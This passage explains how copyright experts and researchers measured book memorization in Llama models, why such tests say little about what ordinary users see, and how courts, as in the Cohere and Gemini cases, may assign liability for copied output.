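The 60% figure is the share of tests that produced a short passage, not the share of a book that the model could recite. Meta had also trained its models further to prevent recitation. Neither expert's result therefore shows how much the weights contained. Cooper and colleagues later found that, by their matched comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. This is compatible with the experts' results, because a passage can score far above unseen text and still almost never appear in the output.

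The experts' tests are also a poor guide to ordinary use, since few people write prompts meant to make a model recite a book. To estimate what users see, an auditor would need to search the replies in a random sample of real conversations for copied text. Developers have those conversations, but outsiders rarely do. A count of striking examples can't show how often copying occurs. In a case against the AI company Cohere, publishers listed 75 examples of copying, 50 of which they said were verbatim. That was enough for the case to proceed, but not to estimate how common copying was, and the complaint concerned text that the system had retrieved.

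A court can hold a company responsible for copied output without deciding what the weights contain. In a case about Google's Gemini chatbot, an adviser to the European Union's top court said the company may be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges agree, developers will have a reason to block copied news articles whether they come from the weights or a web search.
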